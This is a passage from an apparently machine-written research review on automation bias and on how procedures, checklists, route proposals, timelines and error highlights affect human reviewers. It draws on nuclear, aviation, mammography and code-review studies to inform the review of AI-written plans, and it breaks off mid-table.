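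Questioning a procedure also takes time away from following it. Some crews dealing with the leak split up, with one group working through the steps while the other looked for the source. These crews reached the procedure for cooling the plant after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that stayed together and switched between the two tasks. Part of this gap is due to the scenarios, since most of the crews that stayed together faced the harder leak at the second plant. But the crews that split up were faster at both plants, by 8 minutes at one and 24 at the other. The two groups in a split crew also had to warn each other before acting. In one crew, the group looking for the leak had shut off a cooling circuit that the other group needed for its next step.

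### Procedures on a screen

Paper procedures are awkward when several are in use at once, because operators have to turn pages and remember their place in each. Computerised procedures can keep track of it for them. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes three industry categories of these systems. The first only displays the text. The second adds live readings and can work out whether a step's conditions are met. The third also lets operators control equipment from within the procedure. Only the first is close to a pure change of format, since the others add information and take over part of the checking.

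*Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, a 1995 study by Converse, compared computerized emergency procedures with paper ones. COPMA-II showed the instructions beside a flowchart of the crew's progress and monitored selected readings automatically. Eight teams, each with two licensed operators, ran a scaled-down reactor facility at North Carolina State University. After four hours of training, each team handled one simulated accident with paper procedures and another with COPMA-II. The accidents were a small leak of cooling water and a burst steam generator tube.

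| | COPMA-II compared with paper |
|---|---|
| Errors in accidents | About half as many |
| Time to start a procedure in accidents | Longer |
| Errors and time in normal operation | No difference |
| Mental workload | No consistent difference |

Half as many errors is a large gain for people who had barely used the system, and Converse argues that in an accident it probably matters more than a slower start. But the gain depends on how the study defined an error, which was any departure from an ideal sequence of steps fixed in advance. Several operators commented that COPMA-II didn't let them preview later steps, which they could do on paper. The study counted looking ahead on paper as an error, even if it did no harm.

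The crews observed by Roth and colleagues benefited from this freedom. They looked ahead, returned to earlier steps and consulted other procedures in parallel, and so some of them escaped from loops or found guidance that the official route didn't include. A system that keeps people on the path may therefore prevent useful departures as well as careless ones. Converse couldn't distinguish the two, because the test compared crews with a known best path and didn't measure whether they would notice if the path was wrong.

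Later studies of computerised procedures also had mixed results. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2020 simulator comparison by Braarud and Svengren in which crews performed better on several checks with a computerised procedure than with paper. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which Taylor and co-workers made a computerised procedure system evaluate steps wrongly, lose the crew's place or shut down altogether. The operators always double-checked the steps themselves but still missed some of the wrong indications. These errors could be especially hard to detect when they matched what the operators expected. When the system lost their place, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached.

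The operators did look, but looking was not enough when the screen matched their expectations, which is more worrying than if they had been lazy. An approval screen that puts a tick beside each step of an AI-written plan could have the same effect on a reviewer who carefully rereads every step.

Four French N4 reactors went into service in the 1990s with procedures that the computer helped to select. According to Tasset and Labarthe, as summarised by Fernandes and colleagues, operators found the logic of the procedures difficult and tended to accept the system's recommendations when in doubt. The account gives no rate for this overreliance. During a 1998 incident at the Civaux plant, the operators took actions that the current procedure didn't require, and they lost time because they had to work outside the system to do so.

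Departing from a procedure is not always an improvement either. Massaiu and Holmgren studied crews in complex simulated emergencies and found that 67% of the crews' deliberate adaptations had positive consequences. A computerised system that makes every departure slower would discourage these helpful adaptations along with the rest. Designers could instead let people look anywhere in the procedure but ask for confirmation before they act out of order, though none of these experiments tested that compromise.

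### Checklists in the cockpit

Airline pilots use checklists in two main ways. For routine stages such as preparing for take-off, they usually set the controls from memory, then one pilot reads out each item, such as the flaps, and the other checks it and states its setting. With this challenge-response method, pilots check every control after setting it. In an emergency, they more often use the read-do method, in which they read an item, carry it out and go on to the next. This method suits tasks too rare to learn by heart, but it has no second pass to catch a skipped line.

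In field research for NASA around 1990, Degani and Wiener watched airline crews from a spare cockpit seat and interviewed pilots. They saw pilots run several checklist items together, answer from memory, or reply with the expected setting without really looking. In the last case, the pilot answers the item without checking it, like a reviewer who ticks every box on an approval screen after reading only the labels.

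Interruptions are another danger, because a paper checklist doesn't show where the pilots stopped. It also doesn't show whether anyone has read it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit because its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, were not extended. US investigators concluded that the crew had failed to use the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to check the flaps and slats.

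Degani later reviewed research on legibility and recommended, among other things, that designers avoid long passages in capitals and leave enough space for pilots to find the right line in poor light. Such changes can prevent pilots from misreading or skipping an item, but they don't help the crew notice that it has opened the wrong checklist. Opening the wrong one is a particular risk in cockpits because pilots usually choose an emergency checklist by identifying the fault. In this respect, the quick-reference handbook, which contains the checklists for faults and emergencies, resembles the old event-based procedures in control rooms more than the symptom-based ones that replaced them.

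### Electronic checklists and the wrong engine

Electronic checklists guard against skipped items by marking each completed item and keeping unfinished ones in view. Some also detect automatically whether a switch is in the right position. In a simulator study reported in 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani compared paper and electronic checklists when the evidence about an engine fire was contradictory.

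During take-off, crews received a fire warning for the first engine. A self-sensing electronic checklist recommended shutting that engine down, but the ordinary engine instruments indicated that the first engine was recovering and the second was more badly damaged. Of the crews with the self-sensing checklist, 75% shut down the first engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. Recordings showed that crews with the self-sensing checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

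The comparison with paper suggests automation bias, but each group had only a few crews, so the gap between 75% and 25% could be partly due to chance. The electronic checklist, unlike the paper one, also sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended an action, and either feature could have made crews stop looking. The study is therefore weak evidence against putting a checklist on a screen and stronger evidence against adding automatic recommendations to it.

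The layout of a checklist can also fail crews who promptly start the closest one available. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left New York. The pilots turned to the checklist for the loss of both engines, which was written for a failure at high altitude, with time for several restart attempts. The steps for landing on water came towards the end. The crew had completed about a third of the list when the aircraft came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

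The captain had switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before that step in the checklist, which kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight controls working normally. An electronic checklist that enforced the written order would have delayed this. One that only kept track of the crew's place would not have corrected the assumption about altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

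## Automated flight plans and schedules shown on maps and timelines

Pilots often have to change their route after take-off because a storm has moved or an airport has closed. Researchers have tested software that proposes these changes. Their experiments resemble plan review because a person receives a finished plan, sometimes a bad one, and decides whether to use it.

### Three ways to get a new route

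*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested 30 airline pilots on a program with two screens. The left screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft and up to four possible routes. Pilots could zoom in and overlay the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The right screen showed a spreadsheet-like flight log with the altitude, fuel and turbulence for each leg of a route. Below the log, pilots could compare the arrival time, remaining fuel and total distance of all the routes.

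Ten pilots were randomly assigned to each of three versions of the program. With the sketching version, they drew a new route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools and also showed a proposed route on the map from the start. All 30 pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud as they went.

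### The gap between two thunderstorms

For the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would lead the software to a poor proposal. Because the program treated forecasts as certain, it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, when a western route was better. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown together.

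| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four pilots versus one). By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about three out of ten experiments.

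At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the bad route must have looked at an alternative first. Layton and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for pilots who explored alternatives and those who didn't, but only one pilot in the group failed to explore a second kind of route. An approval screen that only requires reviewers to open an alternative plan might therefore not stop them from accepting a bad one.

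Nor did the group accept whatever the computer offered. On the first flight, where the proposal was reasonable, nine of the ten took it.

The four pilots who chose the eastern route also knew enough to reject it. After the test, the researchers asked everyone to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including any they hadn't considered. Smith and McCoy (1991) report in *Enroute Flight Planning* that all four then judged their own choice very poor. The questions may have hinted that something was wrong, but they also made the pilots compare whole routes, which several had not done during the task.

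### How the proposal changed the comparison

Layton and colleagues object to explaining these choices as overreliance. They argue that the word describes the outcome but gives a designer little idea of what to change. They instead propose that seeing a proposal changes which data people look at and how they weigh it. The clearest evidence for this comes from the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area.

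All 30 pilots on that flight went north of a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the software accepted its proposal, which turned south soon after passing the storms. Only two of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route, while six stayed farther north.

The sketching pilots had to build the route one leg at a time. To choose the leg at the turning point, they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted. Most of the others looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed to clear the weather, and never examined that turn closely. All the sketching pilots displayed the airways from which the route was built, but only half of the automatic group did.

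The researchers considered both northern routes acceptable, so the extra caution wasn't necessarily better. They also admit they hadn't predicted this caution. Like the pilots with the automatic version, they had not thought enough about how the forecast could be wrong.

On the Cheyenne flight, several pilots in the automatic group checked their own alternative more strictly than the proposed route. They noted the proposed eastern route, produced a western one and checked it for turbulence. They found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route and accepted the proposed one. They gave no sign of considering how the storms beside the eastern route might develop.

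The evidence that proposals change how people weigh data is stronger than the evidence that they change which data people look at. On the Cheyenne flight, all 30 pilots displayed the storm radar, and the groups didn't differ reliably in which other weather information they opened. Much of the explanation therefore rests on what pilots said while working.

Making people plan for themselves did not always prevent mistakes either. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had no proposal from the computer. At each navigation point he picked whichever next point looked safest, and these choices took him between the two worst storms. He never compared the whole route with a western one. A reviewer who approves a plan step by step could make the same mistake.

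Withholding the software's proposals also led some pilots to choose worse routes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the sketching pilots hadn't looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to the software's routes, 19 went north. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

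Layton and colleagues suggest that the software show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to choose, or warn the pilot when a route runs close to developing weather. They didn't test either idea, and they caution that people might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Separating timing from visual format

All three groups had the same map and flight log, so using a map rather than a table can't explain the differences between them. It is less clear whether timing caused them. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, by Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), covers the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. It concludes that seeing a proposal early in their own evaluation can influence how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor proposal can strongly push them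 towards a poor decision.

However, the sketching pilots never saw a computer's proposal, so comparing them with the automatic group tests the effect of having a proposal, not of having it early. Comparing the on-request and automatic versions comes closer to testing timing, and almost equal numbers of pilots chose the eastern route, three with the on-request version and four with the automatic one. Even this comparison is imperfect, because pilots who asked for a route and allowed light turbulence and rain were offered the western one. A proper test would show every pilot the same eastern route, half at the start and half after they had drawn their own.

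A later experiment separates the suggested route from the map more clearly. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022), eight helicopter pilots flew in a simulator with three displays. One was a plain map of targets and bad weather. Another added a suggested route to the same map. The third added an area containing every safe turning point, with curves showing how much distance each would add, and left the choice to the pilot.

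The software behind the last two displays could plan only routes with a single turn, and it sometimes missed a new patch of bad weather. The researchers tested the pilots in both situations. In the first, the shortest route ran through a gap between two patches and needed two turns. All eight pilots found it with the plain map and seven with the display of safe turning points, but only two found it with the display that suggested a route.

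In the other situation, the suggested route ran straight through a new patch that was visible on the map. Pilots could see that the suggestion was wrong, yet half of them went round the patch in the direction it had indicated, which was the longer way. The difference between displays was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across both situations, pilots made the best choice 6 times out of 16 with the suggestion and 14 times out of 16 with each of the other displays.

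The pilots nevertheless felt most confident using the display with the suggestion, and their confidence ratings stayed high even when the suggestion was obviously wrong. Such confidence can lead pilots to misjudge their fuel. After the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots using the suggestion expected to reach the next target but ran out of fuel first. Nobody made that mistake with the plain map, although three cases are too few to rule out chance.

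Adding one line to a map therefore seems to have made pilots less likely to find a better route that the map already showed. The suggestion appeared when the pilot pressed a button, and no pilots decided first and then saw it, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing either. A reviewer of an AI-written plan could still note what she expects it to contain before opening it, to give her something to compare it with, but neither experiment tested this precaution.

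### One van in two places

Maps suit plans in which location matters. Many other plans are schedules, whose flaws often concern what happens at the same time. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples is taking a stall at a Saturday fair and has one van. As a list, its invented plan reads:

```
09:00  Collect stands from storage   van       90 min
09:15  Print price labels            printer   45 min
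10:00  Deliver a customer's order    van       60 min
11:00  Load the stock                van       30 min
11:30  Drive to the fair             van       45 min
```

On a timeline with a row for each piece of equipment:

```
          09:00       10:00       11:00       12:00
Van       [Collect stands  ]      [Load][ Drive ]
                      [ Deliver  ]
Printer      [Labels ]
```

Both versions contain the times needed to find the flaw. With the list, the reviewer has to add 90 minutes to 09:00 to work out that the van won't be back until 10:30, then notice that this conflicts with the delivery two lines below. On the timeline, the reviewer can see that two of the van's bars overlap.

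The benefit depends on what each row represents. If each row showed a member of staff, and different people were collecting the stands and making the delivery, the two bars would be in separate rows and the conflict would be harder to spot. A list could also expose the conflict if it included finishing times and was sorted by vehicle, because "09:00–10:30" would then appear directly above "10:00–11:00".

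Now suppose that a colleague lent the stands to another shop last week. The first step is to collect them from storage, but they aren't there. The bar for this step has the same length and position either way, so no arrangement of the timeline would reveal the flaw. The reviewer would have to know about the loan or ask someone to check.

### Timelines for drone operators and astronauts

M. L. Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied schedule displays for people in charge of several drones. *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies* describes an experiment in which one operator managed four highly automated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The scheduling aid was basically a timeline, and the researchers varied how much help the software gave with it.

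The highest of the four levels was management by exception, in which software acts unless the operator objects. Performance at this level was the best on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets more often. The aid was a timeline at every level, so the result is evidence about automation, not timelines. Cummings and Mitchell also report that when operators had little to do, their strategies changed fairly little as the automation increased.

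Other experiments added graphics that warned of schedule problems. One of these, StarVis, showed current problems and those that a requested change might cause. In *Global vs. local decision support* (Cummings and Brezezinski, 2010), operators performed better and were more aware of the situation when StarVis favoured local solutions than when it favoured the best overall schedule. Their workload was not significantly higher. Both versions used the same basic graphic, so what it helped operators optimise affected their performance.

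*Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* compares StarVis and a second graphic, BarVis, with no such graphic. The graphics also gave operators extra predictions, so this comparison can't show whether the picture itself mattered.

Messages take so long to reach a distant spacecraft that its crew would lose time waiting for controllers on Earth to revise the day's plan. NASA therefore developed Playbook, software that lets astronauts arrange their own activities on a timeline. Their schedules have to satisfy constraints, such as an experiment needing a particular crew member.

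Crews have tried scheduling their own activities on simulated missions, and Zheng (2023) reports that one astronaut had done so aboard the International Space Station. The station trial showed that self-scheduling was possible, but Playbook's features at the time could not handle all the complex constraints of a real schedule. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (Marquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), beginners performed worse when a schedule had many constraints. The researchers suggest that future aids may need to target a specific type of constraint.

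Software can mark any activity that breaks a constraint. This could save a reviewer much searching, but most of the benefit would come from the software's check rather than the map or timeline, because the same mark could appear beside a line in a list. The software can only check rules that someone has entered. It would catch the double-booked van if its data showed that the shop had only one, but would miss the borrowed stands unless someone had recorded the loan.

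The drone and astronaut studies measured how well people managed or built schedules, not how many planted errors they found in someone else's. None of them compared a timeline with a list or table of the same schedule, and such comparisons appear to be rare. The case for using timelines in plan review therefore rests mostly on the theory of cognitive fit, according to which timelines should make overlaps easier to spot. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same schedules as timelines and as lists or tables, some with overlaps, some with false assumptions and some with no errors. The test would also show whether a tidy timeline makes reviewers more likely to approve a schedule with false assumptions.

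## Automated highlighting of mammograms, code and model answers

In the helicopter experiment, pilots who saw a suggested route were less likely to find a better one on the same map. Software that flags suspect places, such as a shadow on an X-ray, a line of code or a number in an answer, can have a similar effect. Reviewers look at the flagged places first, and if a flag is right, they may find an error they would otherwise have missed. But they may also assume that nothing is wrong in the unflagged places and search them less carefully.

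### How many errors the flags must cover

Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in a set of plans without help. Her software then starts to flag errors. She now finds 95% of the flagged errors but only 40% of the others. If the software flags a share r of all errors, she does as well as before when:

0.95r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.60

This gives r = 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. If the flags cover less than that, she finds fewer errors with the software than without it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the software's effect depends on coverage.

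| Flagged errors (of 100) | Flagged errors found | Unflagged errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| 36 | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| 60 | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| 80 | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The break-even point also depends on how much the reviewer relaxes. If she found only 20% of the unflagged errors, the flags would have to cover 53% of all errors. If she searched the unflagged places as carefully as ever, the flags would help at any coverage.

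This calculation overstates the benefit of software that mostly flags obvious errors. Suppose the software flags the easier half of the errors. Without help, the reviewer would have found 75% of these and 45% of the rest, which still averages 60%. With the flags, she finds 95% of the easier errors. If her detection of the others drops by the same 20 points as before, to 25%, her total is again 60%, whereas the earlier calculation would have predicted 67.5%.

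The total also counts every error equally. If the software flagged 80 wrong dates but none of 20 missing safety checks, the reviewer's total would rise from 60 to 84, while the number of missing checks she found would fall from 12 to 8. Missing steps in a plan may well go unflagged, because there is no text to highlight and software can only point them out by adding a comment.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

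In breast screening, trained readers examine mammograms and decide which women to call back for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be cancer. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the marks are missing or in the wrong place. They deliberately included many cases on which the software had failed. Of the 60 cases, 30 had cancer, and the software had marked only ten of those correctly.

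Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks printed on a paper copy of the images and found 52% of the cancers. Because this was surprisingly low, the researchers asked 19 other readers, who found 68%, to judge the same cases without the marks. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Case | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
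| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

On images without marks, readers who had the software missed more cancers but also called back fewer healthy women. In signal detection terms, their response bias (c) rose from about 0.64 to 1.18, while their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.07 to 0.75. Much of the harm therefore came from readers being more willing to clear patients, although they also became somewhat worse at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women. These figures are rough because they rest on only nine unmarked cancers.

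Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. They may also have noticed something ambiguous and then dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but nothing enforced this.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But the group with marks included 12 radiologists, compared with six in the group without them, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain its poorer result. Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see, but after the researchers removed six of these, readers still found fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

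The readers' experience with the software also misled them. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where it failed on only about 16 of 60 cancers, and nobody told them that it would do much worse this time. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. Treating an unmarked image as probably healthy is reasonable if the software seldom misses anything, but these readers had no reliable way to notice that it was now missing more cancers.

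In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, and on average the marks made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data and found opposite effects for different readers and cases. With the marks, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers used the same data to decide where to divide the readers and cases, so the exact size of the loss is doubtful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the marks can't make expert readers miss cancers.

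Later experiments support the main result. According to *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on computer-aided detection, several studies found that people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms in those studies, whereas Alberdi's readers raised slightly fewer with the software than without it.

### Flight monitors, hidden targets and spell-checkers

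People also miss unflagged problems outside medical imaging. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight-monitoring task. An automated aid flagged most, but not all, of the events that required a response. Students with the aid did worse overall than students who had only the instruments, and they missed events that the aid did not flag. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments that were always right. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the same kind of automation bias affected their mammogram readers.

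Yeh and Wickens studied military displays that pointed to targets hidden in a landscape. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a flag on an expensive step may check the cost and overlook a danger in the next step.

In 2005, Galletta and co-workers asked whether spell-checking software needed a warning label. Participants proofread a letter with or without the software's flags. People with strong language skills did much better than others without the flags, but lost most of this advantage when the flags were shown. This resembles the loss among the best mammogram readers, plausibly for the same reason, since skilled reviewers' performance can fall the most when they search less carefully.

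### AI support in Swedish breast screening

Newer software did much better in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial that assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two screening methods in 2021 and 2022. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists saw the scores, and on mammograms that scored 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

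Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
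| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. By the signal detection formulas, d′ was about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without it, so the gain didn't come only from calling women back more readily. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in interval cancers (82 with AI, 93 without) could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support didn't leave substantially more cancers undetected.

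The share of cancers covered may explain part of the contrast with Alberdi's experiment, in which the marks correctly covered a third of the cancers and readers did worse with them. In the earlier British trial, the marks covered almost three quarters of the cancers and made no difference on average. Current software appears to cover more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of one commercial system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

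However, MASAI can't show what the marks alone contributed, because the software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists knew the risk score. The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, and called this a "beneficial bias" in a passage quoted by ITN (2025), a trade publication. Low scores might stop radiologists from calling back healthy women, and high scores might make them more suspicious. The trial had no group in which the same single readers worked without AI, which would have been a useful comparison. Its main results also don't show whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

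A system that flags most of the cancers people already find may not help much with the others. The older version of the commercial system gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave it to 44.5% of interval cancers, so the improvement was only in cancers that radiologists had already caught.

Marks may also be in the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI model correctly located 35% of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong area in another 24%. But radiologists who knew about the cancers could see no sign of 41% of them on the original images, so no reader or software could be expected to find them all.

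### Code reviewers who began with an automated review

In code review, a flag is usually a comment attached to a line, so it gives the reviewer both a location and a reason. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect of such comments on 29 developers. All but one were working professionals, and their median programming experience was ten years.

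The researchers took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 issues in them. Most of the issues made the code harder to understand or maintain. Others made it do the wrong thing, such as a line that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The developers did some reviews without help and started others from a review written by ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4, a 2023 model. They could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.

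In a third set of reviews, the researchers simulated a perfect tool. They wrote comments on every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase them and told the developers that the whole review was automatic. The researchers analysed 24 reviews of each kind.

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
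| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started with the 42% of planted issues that GPT-4 had found ended with about as many as those who started with none. If they kept nine in ten of GPT-4's issues, those would make up about 38 percentage points of the 50% they ended with. They would then have found only about a fifth of the issues GPT-4 had missed, whereas unaided reviewers found about half of all issues. This estimate mixes averages with medians, and GPT-4 may have missed the hardest issues, which people would have found less often in any case.

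The finding of no difference is imprecise. Tufano and colleagues' statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue, and they acknowledge that the study may have been too small.

GPT-4's comments lengthened the list of issues, but the additions were mostly less important. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving an average of 2.2 to the planted issues, 1.8 to other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 to the extra issues from GPT-4. The two raters agreed only moderately but seldom disagreed completely.

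Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with GPT-4's review as without it. But reviewers who began with the same automated comments tended to write about the same places, so as a group they covered 371 lines instead of 484. The inspection experiments showed that a second reader is most useful when she notices different things from the first, so an organisation that has two people check the same work could lose some of that benefit if both see the same flags.

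Even the complete review saved no time. Reviewers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. The longer average times in the table could be due to chance, as could the small differences in confidence, so the flags didn't clearly cause misplaced confidence. But reviewers who had seen GPT-4's comments were no less confident than the others, even though they found few serious issues that GPT-4 had missed.

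Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and co-workers in which 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier reviewers' comments. Some comments helped people notice particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment that explains a type of error might therefore be more useful than a highlight that only shows where an error is, although neither experiment compared the two.

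### What has changed since GPT-4

Current software finds far more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They gave AI review agents the code changes that had introduced these bugs, without telling them that the changes contained bugs. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

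By the invented figures above, coverage of 72% would raise the share of errors that a reviewer finds from 60% to about 80%. A repeat of Tufano's experiment with current agents might well show a benefit. But the agents also miss some of the same bugs that people miss. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that developers had noticed during review, but 64.2% of those they had missed. The two groups of bugs may differ in other ways. An agent that catches almost two thirds of what reviewers missed could still be very useful, but the overall figure overstates how much it would add to a human review.

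Agents also did worse on larger changes and on bugs that they could find only by connecting distant parts of the program. On 800 further tasks from two private collections of code at one large company, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the project, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Some agents trusted misleading comments or descriptions of the change. The same description could mislead a human reviewer, and the absence of a flag would then seem to confirm her mistake.

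The benchmark measures only how many known bugs the agents find, not how many of their other comments are wrong or what people do with them. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 code changes at a company where developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Changes also took longer to complete on average. Yang and colleagues still rely on the experiment with GPT-4 for evidence of how automated reviews affect a reviewer's own search.

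### Highlights inside a model's answer

Some tools highlight parts of an AI model's own answer, either to mark suspected errors or, conversely, to show where statements came from. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) did the latter, using highlights to link facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

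| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students were faster with the highlights but accepted many more of the wrong answers. Their signal detection scores show a stronger bias towards approval (c rose from about 0.11 to 0.45) and a weaker ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14). A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement on right answers could be.

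Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often in practice than in this test, and estimate that highlights would then improve users' overall accuracy. On the figures above, highlights would improve accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. This threshold treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful. With a plan, accepting a wrong answer would often do more harm, and highlights would then be worthwhile only if errors were rarer still.

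Colours that signal doubt worked better in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In it, 120 people used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to compare the cargo space and length of pairs of cars. One group saw plain answers, another saw numbers highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw those numbers highlighted in red and the rest in green.

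On the task where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easier tasks was similar in all three groups. The colours worked by making people check. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with colours followed it up, compared with 2 of the 19 without.

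However, the researchers arranged the tasks so that the model's likely error would usually appear in red. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a well-placed warning, but not how they respond when the model makes a confident error and there is no warning. Even with the colours, over 40% of people chose the wrong car.

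A model's probabilities are often a poor guide to where its errors are. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by Codex, an early coding model. One condition highlighted the pieces of code to which the model had given a low probability. Many of these were harmless, such as the name of a new variable, for which there are many good choices. Another condition highlighted the pieces that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code.

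| | No highlights | Low probability | Often changed |
|---|---|---|---|
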